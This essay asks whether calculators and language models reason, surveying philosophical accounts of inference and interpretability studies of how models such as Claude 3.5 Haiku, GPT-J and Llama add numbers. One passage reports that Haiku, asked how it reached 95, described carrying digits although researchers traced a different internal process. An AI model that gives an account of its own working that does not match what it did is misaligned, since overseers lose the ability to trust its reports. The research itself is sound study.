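# Do calculators, compressors, game bots and malware reason, and how do language models differ?

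## What counts as reasoning

Reasoning is reaching a conclusion from premises or evidence through steps. Philosophers have studied it in people since Aristotle, and computer scientists have tried since the 1950s to build machines that do it. The public began asking whether they had succeeded when language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, started writing out solutions to problems in mathematics, law or planning. People who say these models reason are often asked whether a pocket calculator reasons too, since both take in symbols, do arithmetic in electronic circuits and put out other symbols.

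Someone who finds it absurd that a calculator could reason may conclude that language models do not reason either. Someone else may accept that calculators reason, much as the philosopher Larry Hauser argued that calculating is a kind of thinking. A third possibility is that calculators and language models differ in a way that matters. Choosing between these views requires knowing what reasoning takes beyond steps from premises to a conclusion, and published accounts disagree a good deal about that. The issue is separate from consciousness, although the most demanding account below, which concerns conscious reasoning in people, closely connects the two.

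### Programs, networks and language models

A program is a list of instructions that a computer carries out. In an ordinary program, a programmer has written the procedure. A calculator, for example, adds any two numbers the same way because someone designed it to. A neural network also runs on a computer, but nobody writes the procedure it follows to do its task. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes a network as layers of simple units, or neurons, with a numerical weight on every connection between them. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, applies a fixed function to the sum and passes the result to the next layer. Training runs examples through the network, measures the error in its output and adjusts the weights a little to reduce that error. After millions or billions of examples, the network does the task well.

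A language model predicts text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. It computes a probability for every possible next token given the ones before it, P(tokenᵢ | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁). After "To be or not to", the most probable token might be "be". One run through all the network's layers, called a forward pass, produces one such prediction. The software then adds a token to the text and runs the network again. Nearly all current models are transformers, in which a mechanism called attention updates the numbers that encode one token using those that encode other tokens, so the encoding of "it" can reflect which noun the word refers to.

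Developers first train the network on an enormous body of text, often trillions of words. The resulting model continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. They then train it further on sample conversations and on answers that people have ranked. Millière and Buckner warn against concluding that such a system only predicts tokens, and therefore cannot reason, just because it was originally trained to predict them. They call this inference the redescription fallacy, which mistakes what shaped the system for a full description of how it works.

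A chain of thought is text that a model writes before its answer. Each new token becomes part of the input for the next forward pass, so the model can use its earlier text much as a person uses notes, though experiments are needed to establish whether it does. Companies sell models with extra training in this habit as "reasoning models", but the name is not evidence that they reason. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott warned colleagues against calling parts of their programs UNDERSTAND, because a programmer who does so assumes what they ought to show. He suggested calling the routine something like G0034 and seeing whether anyone was still convinced that it understood.

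### Taking premises as support

*What is inference?* (Boghossian, 2012) describes someone who wakes up, recalls that it rained last night, knows that if it rained, the streets are wet, and concludes that the streets are wet. Paul Boghossian, a philosopher at New York University, asks what makes this an inference and not just one thought after another.

According to Boghossian, a thinker infers a conclusion only if they take the premises to support it and draw it for that reason. This "taking condition" distinguishes inference from one thought merely causing another. A habitual depressive may think "I am having so much fun", and this may regularly cause the thought that there is so much suffering in the world. However direct the causal link, the depressive has not inferred the second thought from the first. The condition also explains why nobody can infer Fermat's Last Theorem straight from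 the axioms of arithmetic, even though it follows from them, because an ordinary person cannot see the axioms as supporting it without the long proof.

John Broome's *Rationality Through Reasoning* (2013) describes reasoning as something a person does, a mental process of operating on the contents of one's attitudes, such as beliefs, by following a rule. In Broome's view, rationality permits such steps but does not require them.

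*Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference* (Boghossian, 2018) discusses machines directly, though they are not its main subject. It lists what people have called inference, including explicit proofs, quick everyday conclusions, and things done by children, animals, the visual system, computers and calculators. Boghossian then picks out the notion that matters in epistemology, the theory of knowledge. In this sense, a thinker who infers makes the premises their own reason for the conclusion, so others can assess the reason as good or bad and hold the thinker responsible for having reasoned well or badly. Machines do not infer in this sense, because at best we hold their designers, builders or users responsible.

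Boghossian stipulates which notion of reasoning he is interested in, and his stated reason for excluding calculators is that people don't hold them responsible. That reason doesn't depend on what happens inside the calculator. It would also exclude a language model, whatever researchers found in its layers. So the account may be right about people and still be of little use for telling one program from another.

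Philip Pettit, whom Boghossian quotes, gave a different reason for exclusion. He argued in 2007 that robots cannot reason because they have no attitudes towards propositions as such. In his view, they cannot ask themselves whether one claim is consistent with another and let the answer guide what they believe. This argument fits a calculator well but is harder to apply to a language model, which can at least write down the question of whether one line follows from another and then continue from its own answer.

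The usual objection to the taking condition is that it is too demanding. A child playing hide-and-seek sees a friend's bicycle against a tree and concludes that the friend must be behind the hedge, since he would not have left it there if he were hiding behind the tree. This looks like reasoning, yet the child may have no concept of a premise or of one claim supporting another. Another objection, familiar from Lewis Carroll, is that the condition leads to a regress if taking premises to support a conclusion needs an inference of its own. Boghossian at first thought this regress could not be overcome, but by 2018 held that in basic cases we just have the intuition that the conclusion follows. On this later view, a general state of mind can guide us without further inference, much as a tennis player can be guided by the intention to hit a backhand if the ball comes to the left. Boghossian also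 thinks that the taking is tacit in quick everyday inferences and that children understand the word "so" early on.

Wright (2012), commenting on Boghossian's paper, concludes that the taking condition should be dropped. Smithies also rejects it in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, arguing that it cannot explain all the knowledge we ordinarily think we gain by inference. *Against Boghossian, Wright and Broome on inference* (2014) proposes a different requirement, that an account of inference should explain why there is something paradoxical in drawing a conclusion while denying that it follows. *Inference and the taking condition* tries to keep the condition by treating taking as an aspect of believing rather than as a separate belief about support. Because philosophers disagree about the condition, a machine's failure to meet it cannot by itself show that the machine does not reason.

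### Inference without reflection

Jake Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, in *Inferential Transitions*, keep Boghossian's contrast between inferring and merely associating, but drop the demand for reflection. Their basic unit is the bare inferential transition, a move from one thought to another that meets three requirements. First, both thoughts have parts that combine as words do in a sentence. Second, a logical rule built into the mind's architecture links the form of one thought to the form of the other. Third, nothing else intervenes to cause the move. A rule is built in if, other things being equal, the system produces the output the rule specifies whenever a thought of the right form occurs. The thinker need not believe the rule or represent it anywhere, which stops Carroll's regress.

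A rule that drops the adjective leads from "Bertha is a brown cow" to "Bertha is a cow", and it would work just as well for lamps. A system with a fixed routine that leads from "it is raining" to "the streets are wet" also follows a rule, but not a logical one, so it does not infer in this sense.

Experiments give the idea some support. In one that Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum cite, Reverberi and colleagues showed people a sentence of the form "if p then q" for 2.5 seconds, then flashed p between masks for 50 milliseconds, too briefly for them to notice. This made q easier to process, but flashing q did not make p easier to process. If the sentence had only created an association between p and q, one would expect the effect in both directions. Inference and association also differ in what it takes to change them. If you learn that bananas are really red and that you have been the victim of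 a prank, you stop inferring that a banana is yellow. Argument does not remove an association, which fades only when the two things repeatedly appear apart.

The account assumes that thoughts have sentence-like parts, which some cognitive scientists reject. It also has the awkward consequence that going from "apples are red" to "apples are coloured" is an inference only if the thinker also represents the link, "if something is red, it is coloured"; otherwise it is an association. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum accept this consequence and treat it as a prediction that experiments could test.

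The part about rules describes many computer programs, but those programs may not have thoughts for the rules to work on. *What's So Special About Reasoning?* (2023) argues that moving the beads of an abacus is not inference because the beads are not beliefs, even though they may represent whole numbers and moving them may be arithmetic. Much of the resistance to saying that calculators reason probably comes from doubt that their states are thoughts, rather than doubt that they follow rules.

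### General rules and learned associations

To judge whether neural networks reason, we need a distinction that does not presuppose sentence-like thoughts. *Moving beyond content-specific computation in artificial neural networks* (Shea, 2021) provides one. A basic image network learns to answer "train" to some pictures and "cherry" to others. To a first approximation, how it should classify the trains has no bearing on how it should classify the cherries. Shea calls this content-specific computation; a plainer name is "learned association". The alternative is a general rule, which applies the same principle to every input, whatever the input is about. Examples are "From P, and if P then Q, conclude Q" and column addition.

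Learned associations give quick answers after training, but they need a lot of data, and new training can overwrite old skills (catastrophic forgetting). General rules carry over to new cases but take more processing when they are used. Shea thinks that human thought uses both, connected by concepts, and that networks need both to come close to it.

Shea's distinction applies to the patterns of activity across a layer, because that is where a network differs from a classical program. At the level of single neurons, every network runs on general rules, since each neuron multiplies and adds in the same way whatever the picture shows. The physics of the chip is more uniform still. The remark that a language model is "only doing arithmetic" is therefore true but loses much of its force, because a network of pure associations and a network with general rules look alike at that level.

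The distinction is not a complete account of reasoning, and Shea does not offer it as one. If reasoning were just applying a general rule, a calculator would reason, because it has a general rule for addition, and most of what an image network does would not count as reasoning.

### A lower bound for animals

Some philosophers ask what the minimum requirements for reasoning are. Hilary Kornblith, whose view Boghossian discusses, contrasts a frog with a piping plover. The frog will repeatedly suck up pieces of birdshot that roll past, as if they were flies, without learning anything. The plover feigns a broken wing to lure predators away from its nest, but stops doing so for a particular animal once it learns from experience that the animal is harmless. Kornblith counts this as reasoning because the bird combines new information with old, and the states that carry the information interact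 on the basis of their content.

Cameron Buckner's "Rational Inference: The Lowest Bounds" (2019) proposes a way an animal might be rational without language. It describes practical inference as basically a judgement about categories, in which the animal treats its present situation as one of a certain kind because it resembles others of that kind. This judgement can be rational if the features the animal compares fit how its environment works.

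Boghossian replies to Kornblith with the example of the depressive again, whose gloomy thought also depends on the content of the cheerful one. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum add that early stages of perception pass Kornblith's test although they involve no inference. These are fair objections to the bound as a definition of inference. Yet Boghossian grants that transitions of Kornblith's sort may well be what tempts us to speak of inference in animals and machines. Buckner's version would put an image network nearer to the bound than a calculator, because the network sorts by resemblance and the calculator does not. That would reverse the expected order, which is the one a test for general rules gives.

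### Reasoning as exact rule application

*Beyond Reasoning Zombies* (Rachel Lawrence and Maasch, 2025) defines reasoning for artificial intelligence, whereas all the accounts so far began with minds. Lawrence and Maasch presented a revised version at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2026. Under the paper's informal definition, a system reasons when it picks rules and applies them one after another to its existing beliefs and evidence, so that its beliefs change in a principled way.

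The formal definition, as Lawrence and Maasch, in *What is AI Reasoning?*, state it, starts from the system's state at step t:

Sₜ = ⟨Bₜ, Eₜ, Rₜ⟩

B stands for the current beliefs, which are the results of earlier steps or starting assumptions. E is the evidence from outside that has come in so far, and R is the set of rules. There are two sorts of rule. A local rule r takes beliefs and evidence and returns new beliefs. A meta rule m takes the rules themselves, together with beliefs and evidence, and returns a new set of rules. Each step brings in any new evidence and then applies one rule of each sort:

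Bₜ = r(Bₜ₋₁, Eₜ)

Rₜ = m(Rₜ₋₁, Bₜ, Eₜ)

Reasoning is repeating this step, where every new belief must come from applying a rule in the current set to the previous state and the new evidence. In the rain example, the starting belief is "if it rained, the streets are wet", the evidence is that it rained, and the rule is "from P, and if P then Q, conclude Q". Applying the rule once adds the belief that the streets are wet. The meta rule may leave the rules unchanged.

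A step is valid if it comes from applying one of the rules, and sound if the beliefs, evidence and rules are also true. Lawrence and Maasch insist that the application be exact, "not partially, not approximately, not sometimes". A rule may itself deal in probabilities, as Bayes' rule does, but the system must follow it exactly. How the system picks its rules does not affect validity, so it may pick at random or even with the aim of doing harm. They treat the choice of rules, the goal and the decision when to stop as part of the reasoner, a goal-directed decision-maker, and not of the reasoning itself. This separation makes sense because a prover that applies sound rules aimlessly still proves whatever it reaches, just as a bad chess player who makes only legal moves is still playing chess.

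The 2025 preprint uses the term "reasoning zombie" for a system that produces reasoning-like text without such a process behind it. The term comes from philosophers' imaginary beings that behave like conscious people but have no inner experience. Lawrence and Maasch think imperfect zombies already exist, but they leave open whether today's reasoning models are among them. *What is AI reasoning?* (Lawrence and Maasch, 2026), the slides for the conference talk, draws the same contrast between reasoning and "superficial emulation" without mentioning zombies.

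Lawrence and Maasch acknowledge that the definition includes trivial programs. Any fixed algorithm meets it, as a case where exactly one rule applies at each step and no new evidence arrives, so a calculator reasons by this standard. So does a program that answers "4" to every question, which they describe as meeting the standard vacuously. They recommend that, in practice, researchers also show that the process is useful and not trivial for the purpose at hand. That is sensible advice, but it means the definition itself doesn't capture the interesting difference between a calculator and a mathematician.

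Whether a system applies rules exactly can't be determined until someone has named the rules. Every forward pass of a language model applies the arithmetic of its weights. If that arithmetic is the rule set, every step is valid and no language model could be a zombie. If the rule set is logic or column addition, only experiments can show whether the model's steps are valid. Lawrence and Maasch leave it to the researcher to specify the rules and show that the system applies them.

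A standard of exactness is hard to apply to people, who forget carries and lose track of negations. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum explain such mistakes using the linguists' distinction between competence and performance: a mind may have a built-in rule but follow it in only a small percentage of cases because of limited memory or other faults. This doesn't contradict Lawrence and Maasch, who make no claims about people. But comparing people with machines requires one standard for both. If every step must be exact, people often fail to reason, but if it is enough that a rule is at work beneath the mistakes, a network that makes mistakes may qualify too.

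### Search and imitation

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) defines reasoning as search, and traces the idea to John Locke, for whom the mind reasons when it cannot compare two ideas directly and has to look for others to connect them. On this view, an answer that comes at once is comprehension or memory, even if it is right. A calculator would not count as reasoning, because it never searches.

Lawrence and Maasch disagree, arguing that search can help reasoning but is not necessary for it. They quote Herbert Simon, a founder of artificial intelligence, on a program that derives new theorems from axioms until it reaches the target theorem. One can describe the program as searching, if the focus is on how it finds the theorem, or as reasoning, if the focus is on whether each line follows. The field is split on whether reasoning involves a search process. In a survey they cite from the Association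 for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 44.7% of respondents agreed that it does.

*Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) is more permissive. It holds that some reasoning consists purely in imitating the principles of reasoning, so understanding is useful but optional, as when people use a learnt shortcut without grasping why it works. Such reasoning stays brittle and prone to errors of common sense. The view seems right about some human habits, but it makes it harder to say when an imitation is too poor to count as reasoning.

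### Why the output does not settle it

A system may solve problems that people solve by reasoning without reasoning itself, so we also need to look at how it reaches its answers. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that, as Millière and Buckner recount it, holds an intelligent conversation by finding the user's words in a giant database of all possible exchanges and giving the reply stored there. The machine could pass for a clever person, although it only looks up its replies and works nothing out.

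The same contrast appears in addition. Consider a lookup table, a stored list that pairs every possible input with its output, for adding two numbers of up to ten digits. Each number has 10¹⁰ possible values, so the table needs 10²⁰ entries. At five bytes per sum, it would fill about 500 million one-terabyte drives. A child adding in columns needs only 200 entries, the sums of two single digits with and without a carry, and uses one for each column. The table and the child give the same answers for numbers of up to ten digits, but they use different methods, and only the child's method extends to eleven digits, by repeating the same step for one more column.

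Block's machine is also an awkward case for defining reasoning as exact rule application. Looking up an entry is a rule, and the machine applies it perfectly, so Lawrence and Maasch's definition, taken literally, would make it a valid reasoner and not a zombie.

Language models are not literally lookup tables. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ possible inputs of twenty tokens, far more than anything could store. Millière and Buckner point out that models memorise some passages word for word, but can memorise only so much and also produce text found nowhere in their training data. A more careful sceptic accepts this but argues that models succeed on problems close to their training examples and fail on more distant ones, and can point to cases where a small change of wording makes performance collapse. Testing this claim requires new problems that differ from the training data in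 controlled ways, and some means of examining what happens inside the model.

### Six questions for any program

Six questions summarize the criteria in the accounts above. They are not a published test, and the answers do not add up to a score.

1. Steps: do later steps use earlier results? The carry in column addition is a simple case. Lawrence and Maasch build this into their definition, although they allow a process of a single step.
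2. Generality: does one rule cover new cases? This is Shea's distinction, and the bare inferential transition depends on it too. Success on inputs unlike those in training is the natural evidence.
3. Representation: do internal states stand for the subject matter, and does the system use them that way? It is not enough to find the information in a network. Researchers have to change the state and see whether the output changes with it. Millière and Buckner cite an experiment in which erasing information about singular and plural from a model impaired its ability to make verbs agree.
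4. Choice: does the system compare options against a goal before it settles on one? For those who define reasoning as search this is the heart of the matter. For Lawrence and Maasch it belongs to the reasoner and not to the reasoning.
5. Revision: does new information change a conclusion? A different answer to a different input does not count, since every calculator gives that. A conclusion already reached has to give way, as the plover's does when an intruder proves harmless.
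6. Support: does the system treat the premises as reasons for the conclusion? This is what remains of the taking condition once responsibility is set aside, and it is the hardest of the six to test from outside.

Block's machine does badly on nearly all of these criteria. It has no intermediate results and no rule that applies beyond its stored entries. It doesn't compare anything with a goal or use one sentence as a reason for another. It might appear to change its mind in conversation, but only because its database contains an exchange in which someone does.

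## A pocket calculator and a language model doing the same sum

Engineers designed every part of a pocket calculator, so we know how it adds. When someone enters 27 + 58, the calculator converts each number to binary, stores it in a small memory called a register, and runs a built-in operation on the stored numbers (Boykis, 2024, *Why are we using LLMs as calculators?*).

### How the calculator adds

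In binary, each place is worth twice the place to its right, so 27 is 11011 (16 + 8 + 2 + 1) and 58 is 111010 (32 + 16 + 8 + 2). The machine adds them using the column addition children learn, except that it carries at two instead of ten. Two 1s make 10, so it writes 0 and carries 1.

| Column | 27 | 58 | Carry in | Digit written | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
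| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 8 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 16 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 32 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 64 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

From the bottom up, the written digits are 1010101, which is 64 + 16 + 4 + 1, or 85.

A circuit called a full adder handles each column. It has three input wires, one for each number's digit (a and b) and one for the incoming carry (c), and it consists of a few gates. An XOR gate gives 1 when its two inputs differ, an AND gate when both are 1, and an OR gate when at least one is. The full adder wires them together like this:

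digit = (a XOR b) XOR c

carry out = (a AND b) OR (c AND (a XOR b))

In the column worth 16, all three inputs are 1. The first XOR gives 0, the second compares that 0 with the carry and gives 1, and the AND gate sends a carry to the next column. Each adder's carry wire runs into the next adder, so a row of them can add numbers with as many binary digits as there are adders. Many pocket calculators store each decimal digit separately as four binary digits, which requires an extra correction step but otherwise works the same way. To subtract, the calculator converts the second number to a negative and uses the same adders. It multiplies by repeated addition and divides by repeated subtraction.

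A full adder's three input wires can carry only eight combinations of 0 and 1, so an eight-row lookup table could replace it without changing the results. The machine can add any pair of numbers that fits in its registers because it applies the same rule to every column, using the carry from the column before.

### Hauser's argument

If steps and a general rule were enough for reasoning, the calculator would already qualify. Larry Hauser made a broader claim, about thinking, in a paper at a 1991 meeting of the American Philosophical Association, where the computer scientist William Rapaport replied to it. Hauser and Rapaport (2005), in *Why Isn't My Pocket Calculator a Thinking Thing?*, present the whole exchange. Hauser calls the calculator Cal and argues:

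1. Calculating is thinking.
2. Cal calculates.
3. Therefore, Cal thinks.

Most people reject the conclusion, although each premise sounds obvious. Hauser uses "calculating" to mean doing arithmetic, and "thinking" to mean having at least one mental property, such as seeing, believing, wanting or calculating. People usually object that Cal doesn't calculate in the sense that people do, because its performance lacks something that real calculation needs. Hauser considers four candidates for what is missing and holds each to the same standard. A test cannot rule out Cal if people would fail it too, or if we could never tell whether people pass it.

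**Consciousness.** A calculator may not really calculate if calculating has to feel like something to whoever does it. Hauser replies that nobody can observe this feeling in anyone else, so if we used it to decide who thinks, we would have to doubt that other people think. We do not seriously doubt that, so we must be deciding on some other basis. His reply counts against using consciousness as a test for thinking, but consciousness could still be part of what thinking is. This matters less for reasoning, since most of the accounts in the previous section do not require consciousness.

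**Autonomy.** People often object that computers only do what we tell them. Hauser asks how we know that we are any freer. If we know by introspection, he argues, this repeats the first objection, because nobody can introspect on another's behalf. Without introspection, it is unclear how we know it even of ourselves. The objector would also have to show that some human acts are free and that no computer's acts could be. Rapaport agrees, and adds that if the objection is that computers are predictable, it is false even of calculators. On many of them, entering a number, pressing × and then pressing = repeatedly raises the number to higher powers, a feature that manuals often leave out.

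**Intentionality** is the philosophers' word for being about something. My thought that 2 + 9 is 11 is about numbers, whereas the marks in a calculator may be about numbers only for the person reading the display. John Searle and Fred Dretske give quite different versions of the objection.

Searle's version rests on the Chinese room, a thought experiment he published in 1980. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in slips of Chinese writing. He looks up the shapes in the rulebook, copies out the shapes it lists as the reply and passes them back. To the people outside, his answers read like a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand a word. Searle argues that a computer running a program does only what the man does, so no program is enough for understanding. He is arguing against the view that Searle (2002) calls Strong AI, that having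 a mind is nothing more than having a program. A common reply is that the man is only part of a system, and that the whole system of man, rulebook and slips understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and work outdoors, which would make him the whole system, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

The Chinese room argument can also be made with arithmetic. A clerk who is given the eight rows of the full adder and two strips of marks, 11011 and 111010, can produce their sum, 1010101, without being told that the marks are numbers. Hauser holds that Cal calculates if it follows a procedure that a person could carry out by hand, and that the person would be calculating too. I doubt that this settles the clerk's case, because a clerk who takes the marks for a knitting pattern does not seem to be thinking about a sum. As Rapaport says, someone who never learned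 to add but follows instructions for pressing a calculator's keys is adding, and can still truthfully say that they don't know how to add.

Hauser's main complaint is that Searle's version reduces to the first objection. If symbols mean something "to" a person only because there is something it is like to understand them, and no public test could detect this, then the argument is still about consciousness.

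Dretske's version avoids that. In *Minds, Machines and Meaning* (1986), Dretske denies that computers handle numerical information in the true sense, because a symbol has to matter to whatever is manipulating it. In an earlier paper, which Hauser discusses, he argued that computers lack the necessary causal links to the world. A person's belief that dogs are animals is about dogs because the sight and sound of dogs could cause it, whereas a line of code linking "dog" to "animal" has no such connection.

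Hauser has two answers. First, the links need not be very direct, since people blind from birth can know that fire engines are red and roughly what colour is, and Helen Keller wrote books about things she had never seen or heard. Second, numbers are an odd case for the theory, because nobody sees or touches a number. Dretske could demand at most an ability to apply numerals in counting. Someone in total sensory deprivation could still count their own breaths, and Hauser thinks Cal could count key presses in much the same way. Rapaport points out that an ordinary calculator can't count its key presses. He thinks it has a better claim anyway, because its wiring links the numerals on the keys and display to internal states that play the part of numbers, and links the + key to an operation on them.

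I think this is enough to say that a state in the calculator stands for 27, but not that it stands for 27 apples or 27 dollars, since the calculator works the same way whichever its user has in mind.

**Unity.** The last objection is that a single ability doesn't make a mind, so calculating counts as thinking only in something with many connected abilities. Hauser asks us to imagine a laptop, Sparky, running a program that copies Cal's procedure exactly. It would be strange if Sparky calculated and Cal did not, merely because Sparky can also do other things. Hauser also quotes Dretske's point that we don't deny that someone can love just because they can't do differential calculus. Anyone who says calculating requires other abilities has to explain which ones, and why.

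### Weak and strong senses of thinking

Rapaport answers by distinguishing two senses of "thinking". In the minimal sense, something thinks if it has at least one mental ability. Cal does, and Hauser's argument is sound, but Rapaport compares the result to saying that a thermostat has beliefs. In the maximal sense, something thinks if it has all or most mental abilities, roughly enough to pass Turing's test by conversing as a person does. In that sense, calculating is not thinking and Cal does not think. On this view, Cal lacks a full theory of arithmetic and an understanding of what it is doing, and it cannot set its own problems or interpret its own output.

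Rapaport also asks how simple a device can be and still think in the minimal sense. In his view, a machine that can only add would still think, and perhaps so would one that can only add 2 and 3. He then describes a "calculator" attributed to the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, a card with "2 + 3" on the front and the answer on the back. Rapaport suspects that the boundary lies between devices that run a procedure and things that only have an answer written on them, but he isn't sure.

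In his rejoinder, Hauser rejects the distinction between two senses of "thinks". He argues that if thinking like us means passing Turing's test, then cats, chimpanzees and porpoises do not think in our sense either. Lake Michigan holds far more water than a glass, but both hold water in the same sense, and he sees no reason to treat "thinks" differently. He also denies that the minimal claim is uninteresting, because Searle and Dretske both reject even that claim.

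Hauser is probably right that Rapaport has found a difference of degree and not a second meaning. But the water comparison assumes that mental ability is a single thing that a calculator has a little of. Mental abilities may instead be separate, so that having one tells us nothing about whether a calculator has another. Hauser's dictionary list of kinds of thinking has "reason" as one of many entries, alongside "intend" and "decide". "Cal thinks", in his sense, therefore implies only that Cal does at least one thing on the list. To conclude that Cal reasons, he would need a different first premise, that calculating is reasoning, and his arguments don't provide it.

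### What makes it addition?

The second premise, that the calculator calculates, looked safe throughout that exchange. In 1982, in a book about Wittgenstein, Saul Kripke raised a problem that threatens even this. Suppose you have never added a number as large as 57. Sanson, in *Meaning and Rule-Following*, quotes Kripke's rival to addition, a function called "quus":

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

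x quus y = 5, otherwise

All your past sums fit quus as well as they fit plus. The two functions give different answers only for sums you haven't done before. For example, 68 + 57 is 125, but 68 quus 57 is 5, and so is 27 quus 58. Kripke's sceptic accepts that 68 plus 57 is 125, but asks what fact about you makes it true that "plus" meant addition all along, and not quus.

It is hard to settle which function a machine computes, just as it is for a person. *Interpretational Semantics* sets out the standard explanation of adding machines, that a system adds if the plus function describes what it does. But a calculator with an eight-digit display gives correct answers only for sums that fit, and countless other functions agree with plus over that range and differ beyond it. We cannot choose between them by asking what the machine would do with a longer display, because that assumes we already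 know how to extend it. And if a worn contact made the display show 5 for 27 + 58, we would call it a fault only because we had already decided that the machine was an adder. Kripke also considers appealing to the designer's intentions, but finds that this leads back to the original question about a person.

Kripke later used this to argue against functionalism, the theory that a mental state is whatever plays the right role in a system's workings. His views on the subject remained largely unpublished, and *Kripke on functionalism* (2016) reconstructs them from the transcript of a 1984 lecture. *Not Even Computing Machines Can Follow Rules* (2012), a chapter in a volume edited by Alan Berger, presents his target as functionalism's strongest point, the idea that a physical computer embodies the diagram of an abstract machine. In *Kripke on functionalism and automata*, Stabler (1987) replied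 that a small and natural addition to the standard account of computing lets us say, without circularity, that a physical system computes a particular function.

Whoever is right, Kripke's puzzle cannot show that people add and calculators do not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* quotes Boghossian's remark that such arguments, if they work at all, work against anything with content, mental or not. Kripke's answer is that a new application of a rule is correct if it survives correction by a community, and users correct calculators too, by returning faulty ones.

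The puzzle has a practical use because it shows why a circuit diagram is better evidence than a list of correct answers. No finite list of correct sums can distinguish an adder from a quus machine that has not yet been given a large number. But a quus machine would need a part that detects when a number reaches 57, and the diagram shows that an ordinary calculator has no such part. This doesn't refute the sceptic, who can ask the same question about each gate, but it is good evidence by ordinary standards. Nobody has such a diagram for a neural network.

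### 36 + 59 inside a language model

Researchers who looked inside networks doing two-digit sums found some memorised answers, but also a good deal more than lookup. Boykis compares what a chatbot does with a sum to a lookup in an enormous table of everything people have written. Lookup is a natural thing to expect for 2 + 2, which must occur many times in the training text.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, answers 36 + 59 without writing any steps. They looked for features, which are patterns of activity that respond to particular kinds of input, and followed how each one affected the next. They found two parallel paths. One estimates the size of the sum, with features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 leading to a feature for a sum near 92. The other finds the last digit, with a feature for a number ending in 6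 plus one ending in 9 leading to a feature for a sum ending in 5. The model combines the two results to get 95.

Neither path is enough alone, but together they leave only one possible answer if the estimate is less than five away from the true sum and the last digit is right. Here the estimate is 92 and the last digit is 5, so the answer is 95, which is three away, rather than 85, which is seven away. This account includes no equivalent of the carry that runs along the calculator's wires. The last-digit path does contain a lookup table, since the model has memorised the sums of single digits, as most people have.

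The researchers then asked the model how it had got 95. It answered that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. A schoolchild would add this way, but the researchers had traced a different process in the model. Their explanation is that the model learned to describe addition by imitating descriptions in its training text, but learned to add separately, by having its weights adjusted until its answers came out right.

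The "6 and 9" feature was also active in text with no plus sign. One example was a table of astronomical measurements, where an observation began at minute 6 and earlier ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the next number was probably 45. Another was a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the feature was active just before the year. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so volume 36 belongs to 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998 instead, which has the same last digit as 9 + 9. This shows that the model was using the feature to predict the year.

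### Circles and rules of thumb

Other groups describe the machinery differently. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three older open models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Llama 3.1 8B, from Meta, got 98.0% right, GPT-J 80.5% and Pythia 6.9B 77.2%. In all three, they found that the internal state for a number a is close to a fixed mixture of nine quantities: a itself, and a cosine and sine

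cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T)

for each of four periods, T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. One can picture each period as a clock face with T hours and the number as the position of the hand. The hand on the 2-hour clock shows whether the number is even, and the hand on the 10-hour clock shows its last digit.

To add two numbers, the model adds their angles. On the 10-hour clock, 36 is at 216 degrees and 59 is at 324. They add up to 540 degrees, a full turn plus 180 degrees, which is the position of 5. On the 100-hour clock, the angles are 129.6 and 212.4 degrees, which add up to 342 degrees, the position of 95. In GPT-J, attention brings the two numbers together at the last token, mostly in layers 9 to 14. The feed-forward layers, which process one token's state at a time, then build the state for the sum in layers 14 to 18, and later feed-forward layers turn it into an answer.

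To check that the model uses this structure, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran it on one sum and replaced the state for the first number with the nine-quantity approximation of a different number. At the best layer, this raised the score of the answer that was correct for the new number by 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they copied in the new number's whole state and 3.09 when they used a smooth curve without the circles. This is strong evidence that the model uses the structure for addition. For whole-number division, multiplying by 1.5 and solving a simple equation, the approximation did worse than a standard statistical summary of the state, so these models' representations of numbers probably have further structure.

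In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied GPT-J, Pythia and two Llama 3 models, and concluded that the models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or memorised answers. Each heuristic is a neuron that fires for a simple pattern in the numbers and slightly raises the scores of certain answers. On 226 − 68, one neuron fires because the result lies between 150 and 180, others fire for other patterns, and together they give 158 the highest score. About 200 neurons per layer, 1.5% of the total, were enough to reproduce most of the behaviour, and the researchers could match 91% of them to a recognisable pattern.

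Knocking out all the neurons for one pattern cut accuracy on the sums it applied to by 29 percentage points on average, from about 95%. Accuracy stayed above zero partly because other heuristics still supported the right answer. When the model got a sum wrong, it still had relevant heuristics, but they promoted the correct answer too weakly. Nikankin and colleagues note that people chose the categories of pattern, and that all four models read several digits as one token, which makes the schoolbook method harder to learn.

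An algorithm with clocks and a bag of heuristics are partly rival theories, but both can describe the same neuron. A neuron that fires when the result is even follows a rule of thumb, and together with other neurons it forms a 2-hour clock. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) support this reading in *Arithmetic in the Wild*. In one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, they found 28 neurons, about 0.2% of that layer's total, which fall into groups that each compute the sum for one period.

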